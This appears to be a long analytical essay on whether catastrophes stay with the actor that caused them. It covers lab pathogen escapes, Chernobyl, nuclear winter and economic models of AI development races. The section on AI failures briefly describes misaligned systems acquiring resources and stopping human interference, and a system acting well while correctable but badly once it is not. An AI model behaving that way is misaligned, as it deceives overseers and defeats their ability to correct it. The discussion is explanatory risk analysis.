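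In *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*, the economist Robin Hanson answered a later version of the theory, from Kaczynski's 2016 book *Anti-Tech Revolution*. Kaczynski had claimed that competitors cannot spare the resources to prepare for infrequent disasters. Hanson called this crazy, because most large competing systems spend a lot on such preparation. He also pointed out that the world has been globally connected for centuries, and its economy has grown enormously in that time. The economy has never shrunk by half, and a total collapse would take at least thirty halvings. Hanson added that anyone who believed the theory should prefer dividing the world into a dozen mostly isolated regions to wrecking civilization.

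Hanson's first point weakens the forest story by showing that competition leaves room for some precaution, but it doesn't show that the precautions are adequate. The economic record is less reassuring, because for most of those centuries no state had a weapon that could have caused a collapse on the scale Kaczynski had in mind. The suggestion about isolated regions deserves more than Hanson's brief mention. Isolation would limit the damage from each failure and protect a restrained region from faster-growing neighbours.

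In a more recent essay, *Our Big Oops*, Hanson worries that cultures face too little selection. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and these to a single elite culture that spans the world. Health, wealth and peace mean that cultures hardly ever die. Hanson fears that cultures drift into harmful habits that nothing corrects, whereas Kaczynski expected a violent breakdown, but both describe a world with too few separate experiments.

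Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, reach a similar conclusion about the environment. They propose that competition between human groups has long favoured larger groups that exploit nature more intensively. Rules that protect a resource tend to come later, and mostly within a society large enough to control all of it. Nations fine polluters at home, for example, much more readily than they fine one another. The problem, they write, is that "we have only one patch", the Earth. For competition to produce good rules for a whole planet, there would have to be many planet-sized societies, each in charge of its own world, so that the badly run ones could fail.

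They also think sequential selection, with its repeated breakdowns, is very unlikely to lead the planet to a durable arrangement. Global reorganisation is slow, and faster competition between groups inside the system pushes the other way.

Their figures show that selection works unevenly on different kinds of actor. There are about 200 nations, which last around 250 years each, and an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. At those rates, fewer than one nation disappears in a typical year, compared with at least 15 million companies. If elimination changes how actors behave, it should change companies far sooner than states, though not necessarily towards restraint. Among large corporations, those with higher revenue tend to emit more carbon, which Waring and colleagues take as a sign that selection currently favours higher emissions.

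Waring and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is new and untested, and they do not think cooperation is impossible. Countries have already agreed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. People can foresee a disaster and negotiate, an ability that the models of group selection leave out. But in their view, humanity would have to build institutions like the Protocol in spite of selection between groups.

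They expect selection to work better when those who cause damage also suffer it. A nation that exhausts the resources of its own territory suffers much of the harm itself, so competition between nations should at least favour looking after those resources. Their examples include strategic oil reserves and support for domestic farming. Companies have no comparable territory, and competition among them should reward acquiring resources and energy even if the harm falls on outsiders or comes later.

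## Whether a catastrophe stays with the actor that caused it

The calculations so far have set the spillover fraction, σ, to zero. If each catastrophe also has some chance of destroying any given bystander, restraint offers less protection.

### The spillover calculation

Let m reckless actors each cause catastrophes at a rate h, while cautious actors cause none. A cautious actor can then die only in other actors' disasters, which happens at the rate mσh. A reckless actor dies in its own disasters at the rate h and in those of the other reckless actors at the rate (m − 1)σh. The difference between the two is

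h + (m − 1)σh − mσh = (1 − σ)h.

However many reckless actors there are, a reckless actor's risk exceeds a cautious actor's by (1 − σ)h. The cautious gain ground on average only if this gap is larger than the reckless actors' growth advantage. If h is 3% a year and the growth advantage is one percentage point, σ must be below two-thirds.

A cautious actor's chance of survival still depends heavily on the number of reckless actors. With one reckless actor and σ = 0.5, a cautious actor perishes at a rate of 1.5% a year and has a 22% chance of lasting a century. With two, the chance is 5%. These figures assume that a new reckless actor replaces each one that perishes. Without replacements, the danger from a lone reckless actor ends when it perishes, and the cautious actor's chance of lasting the century rises to 52%.

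The table keeps one reckless actor in place throughout, with h at 3% and a growth advantage of one point.

| σ | Extra yearly hazard from recklessness | Yearly gain from restraint, net of slower growth | Chance that a cautious actor lasts a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | +2 points | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2.25% | +1.25 points | 47% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | +0.5 points | 22% |
| 0.67 | 1% | 0 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | −0.7 points | 7% |
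| 1 | 0 | −1 point | 5% |

The original reckless actor has a 5% chance of surviving the century in every row. When σ reaches 1, everyone dies in the same event, so elimination no longer favors the cautious, and the reckless grow faster until that event.

The same σ can describe very different dangers. If each catastrophe kills a random half of the bystanders, the first one will kill about fifty of a hundred cautious actors. If half of all catastrophes kill everybody and the rest kill only the actors that caused them, the first one has an even chance of killing all hundred. The average hazard is the same in both cases, but only the first case reliably leaves survivors.

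The formula also assumes that a catastrophe always destroys the actor that caused it, which is often false. If a is the chance that it does, the difference in hazard becomes (a − σ)h. When that actor is better protected than the bystanders, a is below σ, so the difference is negative and reckless actors outlive cautious ones. Real disasters have rarely destroyed a whole state, so their records can't supply values for a and σ directly, but they do show how the harm was divided between the actors responsible and the bystanders.

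### Escaped pathogens

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*). Soviet officials blamed the resulting outbreak on contaminated meat.

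Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from grave markers, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the government had used to pay compensation, because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. They identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. They then mapped where 66 of these 77 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April, and 60 fell within a narrow zone that ran four kilometres from the facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April and seldom did so again that month. The team estimated that the release weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

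The death toll remains uncertain. Dhawan and colleagues cite witnesses who put it at about 105 and an article that claimed as many as a thousand. Whichever figure is right, the damage stayed inside the Soviet Union, so σ between states was zero. But a was also close to zero, because the accident did not threaten the Soviet state. Within the city, most of the harm fell on neighbours. Only five of the 68 dead on the government's list lived in the compound that released the spores. A local accident can therefore leave the actor that caused it in place. Boris Yeltsin did not admit to this one until thirteen years later.

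One accident is little evidence about bioweapons programmes in general. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state programme since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, but suggests that several others almost certainly happened.

The outbreak stayed local largely because people do not catch anthrax from one another. Influenza does spread from person to person. In May 1977 an H1N1 strain that had disappeared among humans turned up in north-eastern China, then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread around the world. Its genes closely matched those of strains from 1949 and 1950, as they might if it had been kept frozen since then. Dhawan and colleagues attribute its return to a laboratory accident, possibly during work on a live vaccine. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied this at the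 time, and nobody has identified the laboratory. The infection was mild in the young, and estimates of the worldwide death toll vary widely.

In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which mosquitoes carry between horses and people, spread from Venezuela into Colombia. It infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300. The virus was identical to a strain that laboratories near the outbreak used to prepare test materials, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped from one of them.

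Such escapes are usually much smaller disasters than these two. Dhawan and colleagues counted 70 between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 caused infections in the community and 29 killed anyone. But once a contagious pathogen is circulating, it affects the population of the state it escaped from much as it affects any other, so a and σ are nearly equal and the careless state gains or loses little relative to others. A state that had vaccinated its own people against a weapon it was developing could even gain relative to others.

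### Chernobyl

Radioactive fallout can spread far from its source, even though it thins out with distance and so should be easier to contain than a virus. A reactor at Chernobyl, about 100 kilometres north of Kyiv, exploded in April 1986, and the fire burned for ten days. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008), the accident contaminated more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, mostly in nearby parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* adds that most people in the northern hemisphere received some radiation from it.

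Doses fell steeply with distance from the reactor. In its summary, UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses the effects of radiation, estimated an average of about 120 millisieverts for 530,000 recovery workers and 30 for 115,000 evacuees. People who stayed in the contaminated areas received about 9 millisieverts over two decades, roughly as much as from one CT scan. UNSCEAR's *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2008) gives their number as 6.4 million, and the average dose for the 98 million residents of the three countries as 1.3 millisieverts.

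Whether this counts as a local disaster depends on who the actor was. In 1986 Belarus, Russia and Ukraine all belonged to the Soviet Union, whose government was responsible for the Chernobyl reactor, so the heaviest damage fell within the state that caused it. The Soviet Union dissolved five years later, leaving its successor states to pay for the consequences. GreenFacts, drawing on the Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group that included several United Nations bodies, reports that Belarus spent 22.3% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991 and 6.1% in 2002. Ukraine was spending 5% to 7% of its budget each year.

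A Belarusian finance official put the state's spending on recovery from the Chernobyl disaster at $19.3 billion between 1990 and 2021, although the reactor was in Ukraine (BelTA, *Belarus’ Chernobyl aftermath recovery costs totaled*, 2022). If costs arrive over decades, the actor that caused the catastrophe may be gone before they fall due, and a successor that never took the risk pays most of them.

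### Nuclear war and self-assured destruction

*Self-assured destruction* (Robock and Toon, 2012) argues that a nuclear attack by either the United States or Russia could be suicidal even if it destroyed the enemy's missiles on the ground and the enemy never fired back. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. The soot would spread around the world, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests in the attacker's own country.

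Smaller arsenals than a superpower's can also cause the effect. In Robock and Toon's smaller case, India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities, using about 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. Temperatures would fall below those of the Little Ice Age. Studies they cite predict that farm output in parts of the United States and China would drop by about 20% for four years and by 10% for a decade.

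In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated the resulting hunger country by country. They fed the cooling from six amounts of soot into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year. The smallest war, with 100 weapons and 5 million tonnes of soot, would kill 27 million people directly and leave 255 million without food. A war between India and Pakistan with 500 larger weapons would produce 47 million tonnes of soot, kill 164 million people directly and leave 2.5 billion without food. In the largest war, 4,400 weapons would hit the United States, Russia, China and four American allies, and 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied would go without food. The Nuclear Famine Project presents the study's results online.

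The table shows the change in available food calories if countries stop trading food and keep raising livestock as before.

| Country | India–Pakistan war, 5 million tonnes of soot | India–Pakistan war, 47 million tonnes | US–Russia war, 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | −4.6% | −21.6% | −66.8% |
| Pakistan | −0.9% | −19.9% | −85.3% |
| China | −14.1% | −83.5% | −99.5% |
| Russia | +1.3% | −90.9% | −99.0% |
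| United States | −11.2% | −86.3% | −98.8% |

In the middle column, the countries at war lose about a fifth of their food to the changed climate, while three countries that stayed out of the war lose more than four-fifths. Cooling damages farming most at high northern latitudes, and India and Pakistan lie further south. The figures leave out the bombing itself, and almost all the people it killed would be in those two countries. But for the climate damage alone, σ exceeds a, and a distant bystander may fare worse than the actor that caused the catastrophe.

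The middle column can also be used to estimate the harm to an attacker that faces no retaliation, because soot spreads worldwide regardless of whose cities burn. A one-sided American strike that lofted 47 million tonnes of soot would cut American food supplies by about 86%.

These figures are not forecasts of what people would eat. If people ate half of the grain that now feeds livestock, the food supply in the United States would rise by 71% after the smallest war, although it would still fall by 79% in the 47-million-tonne case. Even in that case, there would be enough for everyone if food were shared equally around the world, households wasted none, and all livestock feed went to people. Researchers who assume that trade continues and that farming adapts quickly have concluded that many of the famine deaths, and possibly all of them, are avoidable. If trade stops, the outcome also depends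 on whether a country can feed itself, so Australia, with its large wheat harvest, does much better than most.

A later Penn State study simulated maize at 38,572 locations, according to PreventionWeb. DNA India reports that the simulated losses were 7% after a small regional war and up to 80% after a global one, with recovery taking 7 to 12 years. Damage to the ozone layer would add a smaller, slower harm. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the smallest war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra skin-cancer deaths within 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century.

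The weakest step in all these estimates is working out how much soot would reach the stratosphere, which comes before any climate modelling. Researchers disagree about the amount, though most agree that a lot of soot there would cool the planet. Congress asked a National Academies committee to review the evidence. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the committee reported that nobody knows well how much burnable material modern cities contain, how fires would spread through rubble or how high the smoke would rise. The uncertainty accumulates at each step from detonation to famine. The committee did no modelling of its own. It thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and its scenario for a large war involved 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the 150-million-tonne case.

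Scientists' views on this depend partly on where they work. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) reports that university scientists have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. He notes that those laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps a first strike credible, though he accepts that some of their criticisms are sound. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

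If the doubters are right, a successful first strike would leave the attacker largely unharmed, and *a* would be near zero. If Robock and Toon are right, the attacker would suffer, but so would countries that never built a bomb. Self-assured destruction gives a calculating government a reason to hold back, but it does little to help the cautious outlast the reckless if a government attacks anyway.

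### Failures of AI systems

Writers on AI risk mostly treat the loss of control over a very capable system as a shared catastrophe. They have in mind a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Having more resources and preventing people from interfering would help with almost any such goal, and software can run on computers in any country. A careful developer would have no special protection from a rival's system, since its computers would be as useful as anyone else's and its staff as likely to interfere. On this view, both a and σ are close to 1.

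In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that methods for building provably safe AI would be enough, because they seem to help only if good actors build the most powerful systems. One developer's safe design doesn't make another developer's system safe.

Weaker systems can fail without harming everyone. A trading program that misreads the market mainly loses its owner's money, and a coding assistant that deletes a company's database mainly hurts that company. Someone can switch the system off and restore a backup. If AI development includes a long period of serious but stoppable failures, careless developers will suffer more of them. Some may lose their customers or go bankrupt before anyone builds a system that could escape control.

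Whether that would make the later stages safer depends on how well a developer's record with weak systems predicts its record with strong ones. Selection can act on a fault that shows up early and grows worse. But a system might behave well while people could correct it and badly once they could not. Its developer would then look careful until the first failure, and σ for that failure might be 1.

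Some harms also fall mainly on outsiders without destroying anyone. Nielsen mentions misinformation and racial bias, which hurt the public more than the company responsible. Competition alone won't punish developers for these harms, so he suggests taxing AI companies for the damage they cause, including damage from models they release for anyone to use. Such a tax would be much less useful against a catastrophe that left nobody to collect it, and Nielsen acknowledges that future harms are harder to deal with than immediate ones.

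### How common are technologies that nobody can aim?

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compared discovery to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been useful or at worst mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilization that discovers it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

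Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In the spillover calculation, the worst black balls combine σ = 1 with an enormous m. If eight billion people each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of using such a technology, the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.8% a year, and civilization would have a 45% chance of lasting a century. Restraint by almost everyone would not be enough to prevent the catastrophe, and no careful group would survive it.

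Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A calculation by Nielsen makes this less far-fetched. The energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, so energy is not what makes the bomb expensive. The world has been safer because fissile material is hard to produce and governments control it, and nobody knew this in advance.

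Nielsen also describes a hypothetical planet whose inhabitants would not know they were in danger. Fire is unknown there because the air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and the sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin, inert coating. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry, one of them could ignite the magnesium with a little oxygen and a hot spark. The burning magnesium would then draw more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire might consume everything in its path. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, so the example illustrates how ignorance can hide a danger but is not evidence that Earth has a similar one.

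He calls the opposing view the friendly world hypothesis. On this view, humanity is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its end nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global government. One argument for it is that a technology has to be rather unusual to threaten the whole world and yet be impossible to aim. Armies want weapons that kill the enemy and spare their own side, so most military research doesn't pursue such technologies. Fear of attack also leads people to build shelters and other defences.

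But even if most catastrophes stayed with the actor that caused them, a single exception would be enough to destroy the cautious too, and nobody would have to design it. Nuclear winter is an example. Governments built their arsenals to hit particular targets, and scientists began modelling the smoke from a nuclear war only in the early 1980s, when the superpowers had already had nuclear weapons for more than thirty years. If the severe estimates are right, the damage would have been much harder to confine to those targets than the governments believed.

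Another argument for a friendly world is that if disaster were easy to cause, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen thinks this argument is weak when applied to technologies. Even over billions of years, random processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a scientist who understands the subject can search directly for the dangerous ones.

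Nobody can settle the dispute by experiment. Inventing a cheap doomsday device would refute the friendly world hypothesis, but it wouldn't prove that disaster had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen also came to reject his earlier view that the laws of physics and the current state of technology determine whether the hypothesis is true. The danger of a new pathogen depends on how much immunity people have, and the danger of a fire depends on building materials and fire brigades. σ can likewise change while the dangerous technology stays the same.

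This gives some support to Bostrom's recommendation to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks early. He also argues that full protection would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Nielsen is wary of the surveillance this would involve and suspects there are other solutions, but he asks whether people could design surveillance that protects liberty as well as life.

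## How rivals behave when a disaster would hit all of them

Selection cannot favour the cautious when a disaster would destroy everyone, but rivals might still hold back because they foresee the danger. Economists have built several models of this situation, which differ on whether fear of a shared disaster is enough to stop a race.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists in the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) quotes the memoir of Arthur Compton, a project leader, who at first thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. Compton later decided he would stop if the odds of destroying the Earth were worse than about three in a million. The calculated odds were slightly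 lower, and the work continued. The same worry arose in Germany. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise to keep a chain reaction under control, and that this displeased Hitler.

Polborn calls the precision of Compton's limit pure fantasy. The atmosphere either could burn or could not, and the uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Bomb designers sometimes chose the wrong one. An early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had assumed one form of lithium in the fuel would be nearly inert. If a more realistic estimate of the danger in 1942 was 1%, the case for going ahead was much less clear.

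### The most reckless player sets the pace

In Polborn's model, N players each develop a version of the same dangerous technology and choose how far to loosen the restrictions on it. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger. But if any player reaches a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, everyone dies. The least restrained player therefore sets the risk for all of them.

If no catastrophe occurs, the players compete for a prize. A player at strength level x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players, where α measures how decisive strength is. A player twice as strong as its only rival wins two-thirds of the time if α is 1 and eight-ninths if α is 3. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each player, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth v. If v is 0.1, a player fears catastrophe ten times as much as it values victory.

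Suppose one player is more cautious than its rival. Its extra caution makes nobody safer, because the rival's level of caution determines the risk, but it does make the player more likely to lose. The player therefore does better by loosening its restrictions until they match the rival's. All players end up equally cautious, even if some fear catastrophe much more than others.

When all players are equally reckless, one can improve its chance of winning by becoming more reckless, but this also raises the risk of disaster. The player that values victory most is the first to find this worthwhile, so its preferences alone determine which shared levels of recklessness are stable. Complete recklessness is always stable, because no player can reduce the risk by stepping back alone. Polborn, following the economist Jack Hirshleifer, treats the safest stable level as the one the players would naturally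 settle on.

A stable level short of complete recklessness must satisfy

(N − 1)/N² × αv/(1 + v/N) ≤ ε,

where v belongs to the most eager player. The left side measures what that player gains by loosening its restrictions slightly. The right side, ε, is the percentage by which everyone's chance of survival falls when it loosens them by 1%. If loosening them by 1% cuts the chance of survival from 60% to 58.8%, a fall of one-fiftieth, ε is 2.

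With two players, v = 0.1 and α = 3, the left side is 0.071. If risk rises in proportion to x, the safest stable level then carries a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. If strength is far more decisive, with α = 30, the chance is 42%, although both players still fear catastrophe ten times as much as they value winning. With α back at 3, if one player values victory at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the chance rises from 6.7% to 23%, and the other player takes more risk in response. A developer with no rivals would win anyway and have no reason to take the risk.

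Danger is highest with two rivals, as long as nobody values victory more than they fear catastrophe. With ten players, the 6.7% falls to 2.6% and the 42% to 21%. When there are more players, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins, but dying is just as bad for each of them. This result assumes that everyone's technology has the same critical level, so ten developers at a given level are no more dangerous than two. If each developer ran a separate risk, the total danger could grow with the number of developers.

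Fear restrains Polborn's players somewhat. If v falls from 0.1 to 0.05, meaning they fear catastrophe twice as much relative to victory, the chance of catastrophe in the first example falls from 6.7% to 3.5%. But if the technology becomes twice as dangerous at every level, they use it half as much and end up with the same 6.7% risk.

In the basic model, players give up nothing when they loosen restrictions. If they instead had to give something up for each increase in strength, those with little interest in winning could stay more careful than the leader, but they would still face the risk the leader creates.

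### Races in which only the winner's safety counts

In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams race to build a technology, and a careless team can cause a disaster only if it wins. As Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) describe the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the technology first, and its safety level is the chance that no disaster follows. The model also includes enmity, which measures how bad it is to lose to another team, from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as one's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

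If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose a higher level of safety, the second-place team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety.

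Contrary to Polborn's result, adding teams makes this race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

Bova and colleagues examine a windfall clause, which requires the winner to give part of an extremely large profit to good causes. If the winner must give away half, and the teams value those causes as highly as their own profits, the effective enmity in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the leader's safety doubles to 0.8. Firms have the most to gain from such an agreement when the race is most dangerous. However, a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

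### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe may have no effect on a race. Two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan treats as AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. Deployment costs I. With probability q the system is safe and gives the first player to deploy it a prize worth V, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise, each player suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

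first player: qV − (1 − q)D − I
second player: −(1 − q)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better than going second whenever qV exceeds I, however large D is. But going first is profitable only if qV exceeds I + (1 − q)D. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each player deploys despite expecting a loss.

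For example, if q is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000, a player prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but expects to lose by deploying unless the prize is worth more than 262.5. If D rises to 10,000, the second threshold rises to 2,512.5 and the first stays at 12.5. The larger catastrophe only widens the range of prizes for which the race is irrational for both players. If a failure hurt only the player that deployed, D would not cancel, and waiting would protect a player.

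The argument depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys with the same risk, so neither player can choose a world in which nobody deploys. If each could count on the other to wait, waiting would be worth zero, and neither would deploy for a prize below 262.5. Tan acknowledges a more hopeful 2025 result from Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied players choosing before the race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that in the current race rivals accelerate by default, but this is a claim about their intentions, which cannot be proved or disproved with algebra.

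Fear of catastrophe can even speed up Tan's race. Suppose each player believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With D at 1,000, going first then appears to reduce expected losses by 100, ten times the cost of deployment. A player with this belief would deploy even if the prize were worthless, and the more it feared catastrophe, the more it would hurry. Tan suggests that the heads of several AI companies reason this way when they say they must build advanced AI because others would build it less carefully.

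Sharing the prize would also help here, but the share must be large. In the first example, the second player would have to receive about 49% of the prize before the first player would wait as long as is best for the two players together.

### When racing and restraint can both last

Tan's players make one decision at the end of a race, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) watch each other and can change speed at any time. In this model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than capabilities can. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. Once they exceed it, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or rises as the gap between capabilities and safety research widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

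Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances half as fast as capabilities can. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up five percentage points of profit growth a year. If only one slows, it gives up ten. Assume also that the hazard is constant beyond the threshold.

If that hazard is below 5% a year, the firms lose more than they gain even if they slow down together, so they race. Between 5% and 10%, slowing down together is worthwhile, but slowing down while the rival keeps racing is not. Racing together and slowing together are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 10%, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because it can keep the frontier safe until the rival catches up, so permanent racing by both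 firms is no longer stable.

In the middle range, a firm may race even though it has little to gain. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead loses only about 1.5% of its expected value by slowing down against a rival that never slows down. That loss is enough to keep it racing, although both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model internally for some time before its rival learns of it, the firm can build a lead that later retaliation won't erase. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if rivals learn of new models soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay. But the firms in their model know exactly where the danger begins, unlike Polborn's players. Two firms that disagreed about the threshold could each think the other was racing.

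### A race with numbers attached

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the harm from competition by modelling a race among three AI laboratories. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that gets there earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

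The racing laboratories spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that set the best share for them jointly, they would spend 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

The first figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the intensity of the contest until racing laboratories chose to spend half. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The model also leaves out customers' gains from faster progress and assumes that the danger ends when the race does. The figures are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a catastrophe.

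If one laboratory slowed to 0.06% on its own, its two rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If every laboratory instead raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because the laboratories would race faster.

In Gan's model, laboratories race harder as their number grows, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. In the main version, the total danger at a given speed stays fixed as laboratories join, so each accounts for a smaller share of it and has less reason to slow down. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual laboratories may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up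 to five laboratories.

### Where the models part ways

| Model | What sets the risk | What one actor's restraint achieves | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polborn | The least restrained player | Nothing, if a rival is already as loose | Less risk |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | The winner's safety | A leader can be safer if its lead is large | More risk |
| Tan | The first system deployed | Nothing, since the rival deploys instead | No change to the main result |
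| Fudenberg and Koh | How far the frontier is ahead of safety | A leader can stop the danger for a time | Not modelled |
| Gan | The sum of all laboratories' hazards | About a quarter of what a common rule achieves | More risk |

The disagreement about numbers comes mostly from different assumptions about how the dangers combine. Polborn's result applies when the danger depends on an unknown fact about nature, such as whether the atmosphere can burn, because once one bomb has tested it, a second of the same size adds no danger. Gan's result applies to accidents that each laboratory might cause separately. AI could involve both kinds of risk, since laboratories use similar methods but make their own mistakes.

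Whether the prospect of a bigger catastrophe deters rivals depends on whether holding back can prevent it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because a leader that slows down lowers the danger at once and its rival may slow down too. Tan assumes that holding back cannot prevent the catastrophe. In reality, a government or company may not know which situation it is in until it has tried slowing down, and if its rival keeps racing, it will have lost part of its lead.

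### The pacing proposals of 2026

AI companies have begun to try to coordinate. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone and calls for the US government to support international tools for slowing down together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slower progress in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Six large technology companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits the same month. The accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

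On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that this is a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to areas such as alignment.

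In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project considers Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Six weeks is a large part of one company's lead, but its rivals can keep working in the meantime, so the company bears most of the burden and the world may gain little extra time.

Anthropic promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Waiting 14 days after each new AI model delayed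 superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting 60 days, the lower end of what Amodei proposes for the industry, delayed it by 126. Researchers lose little during the wait because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

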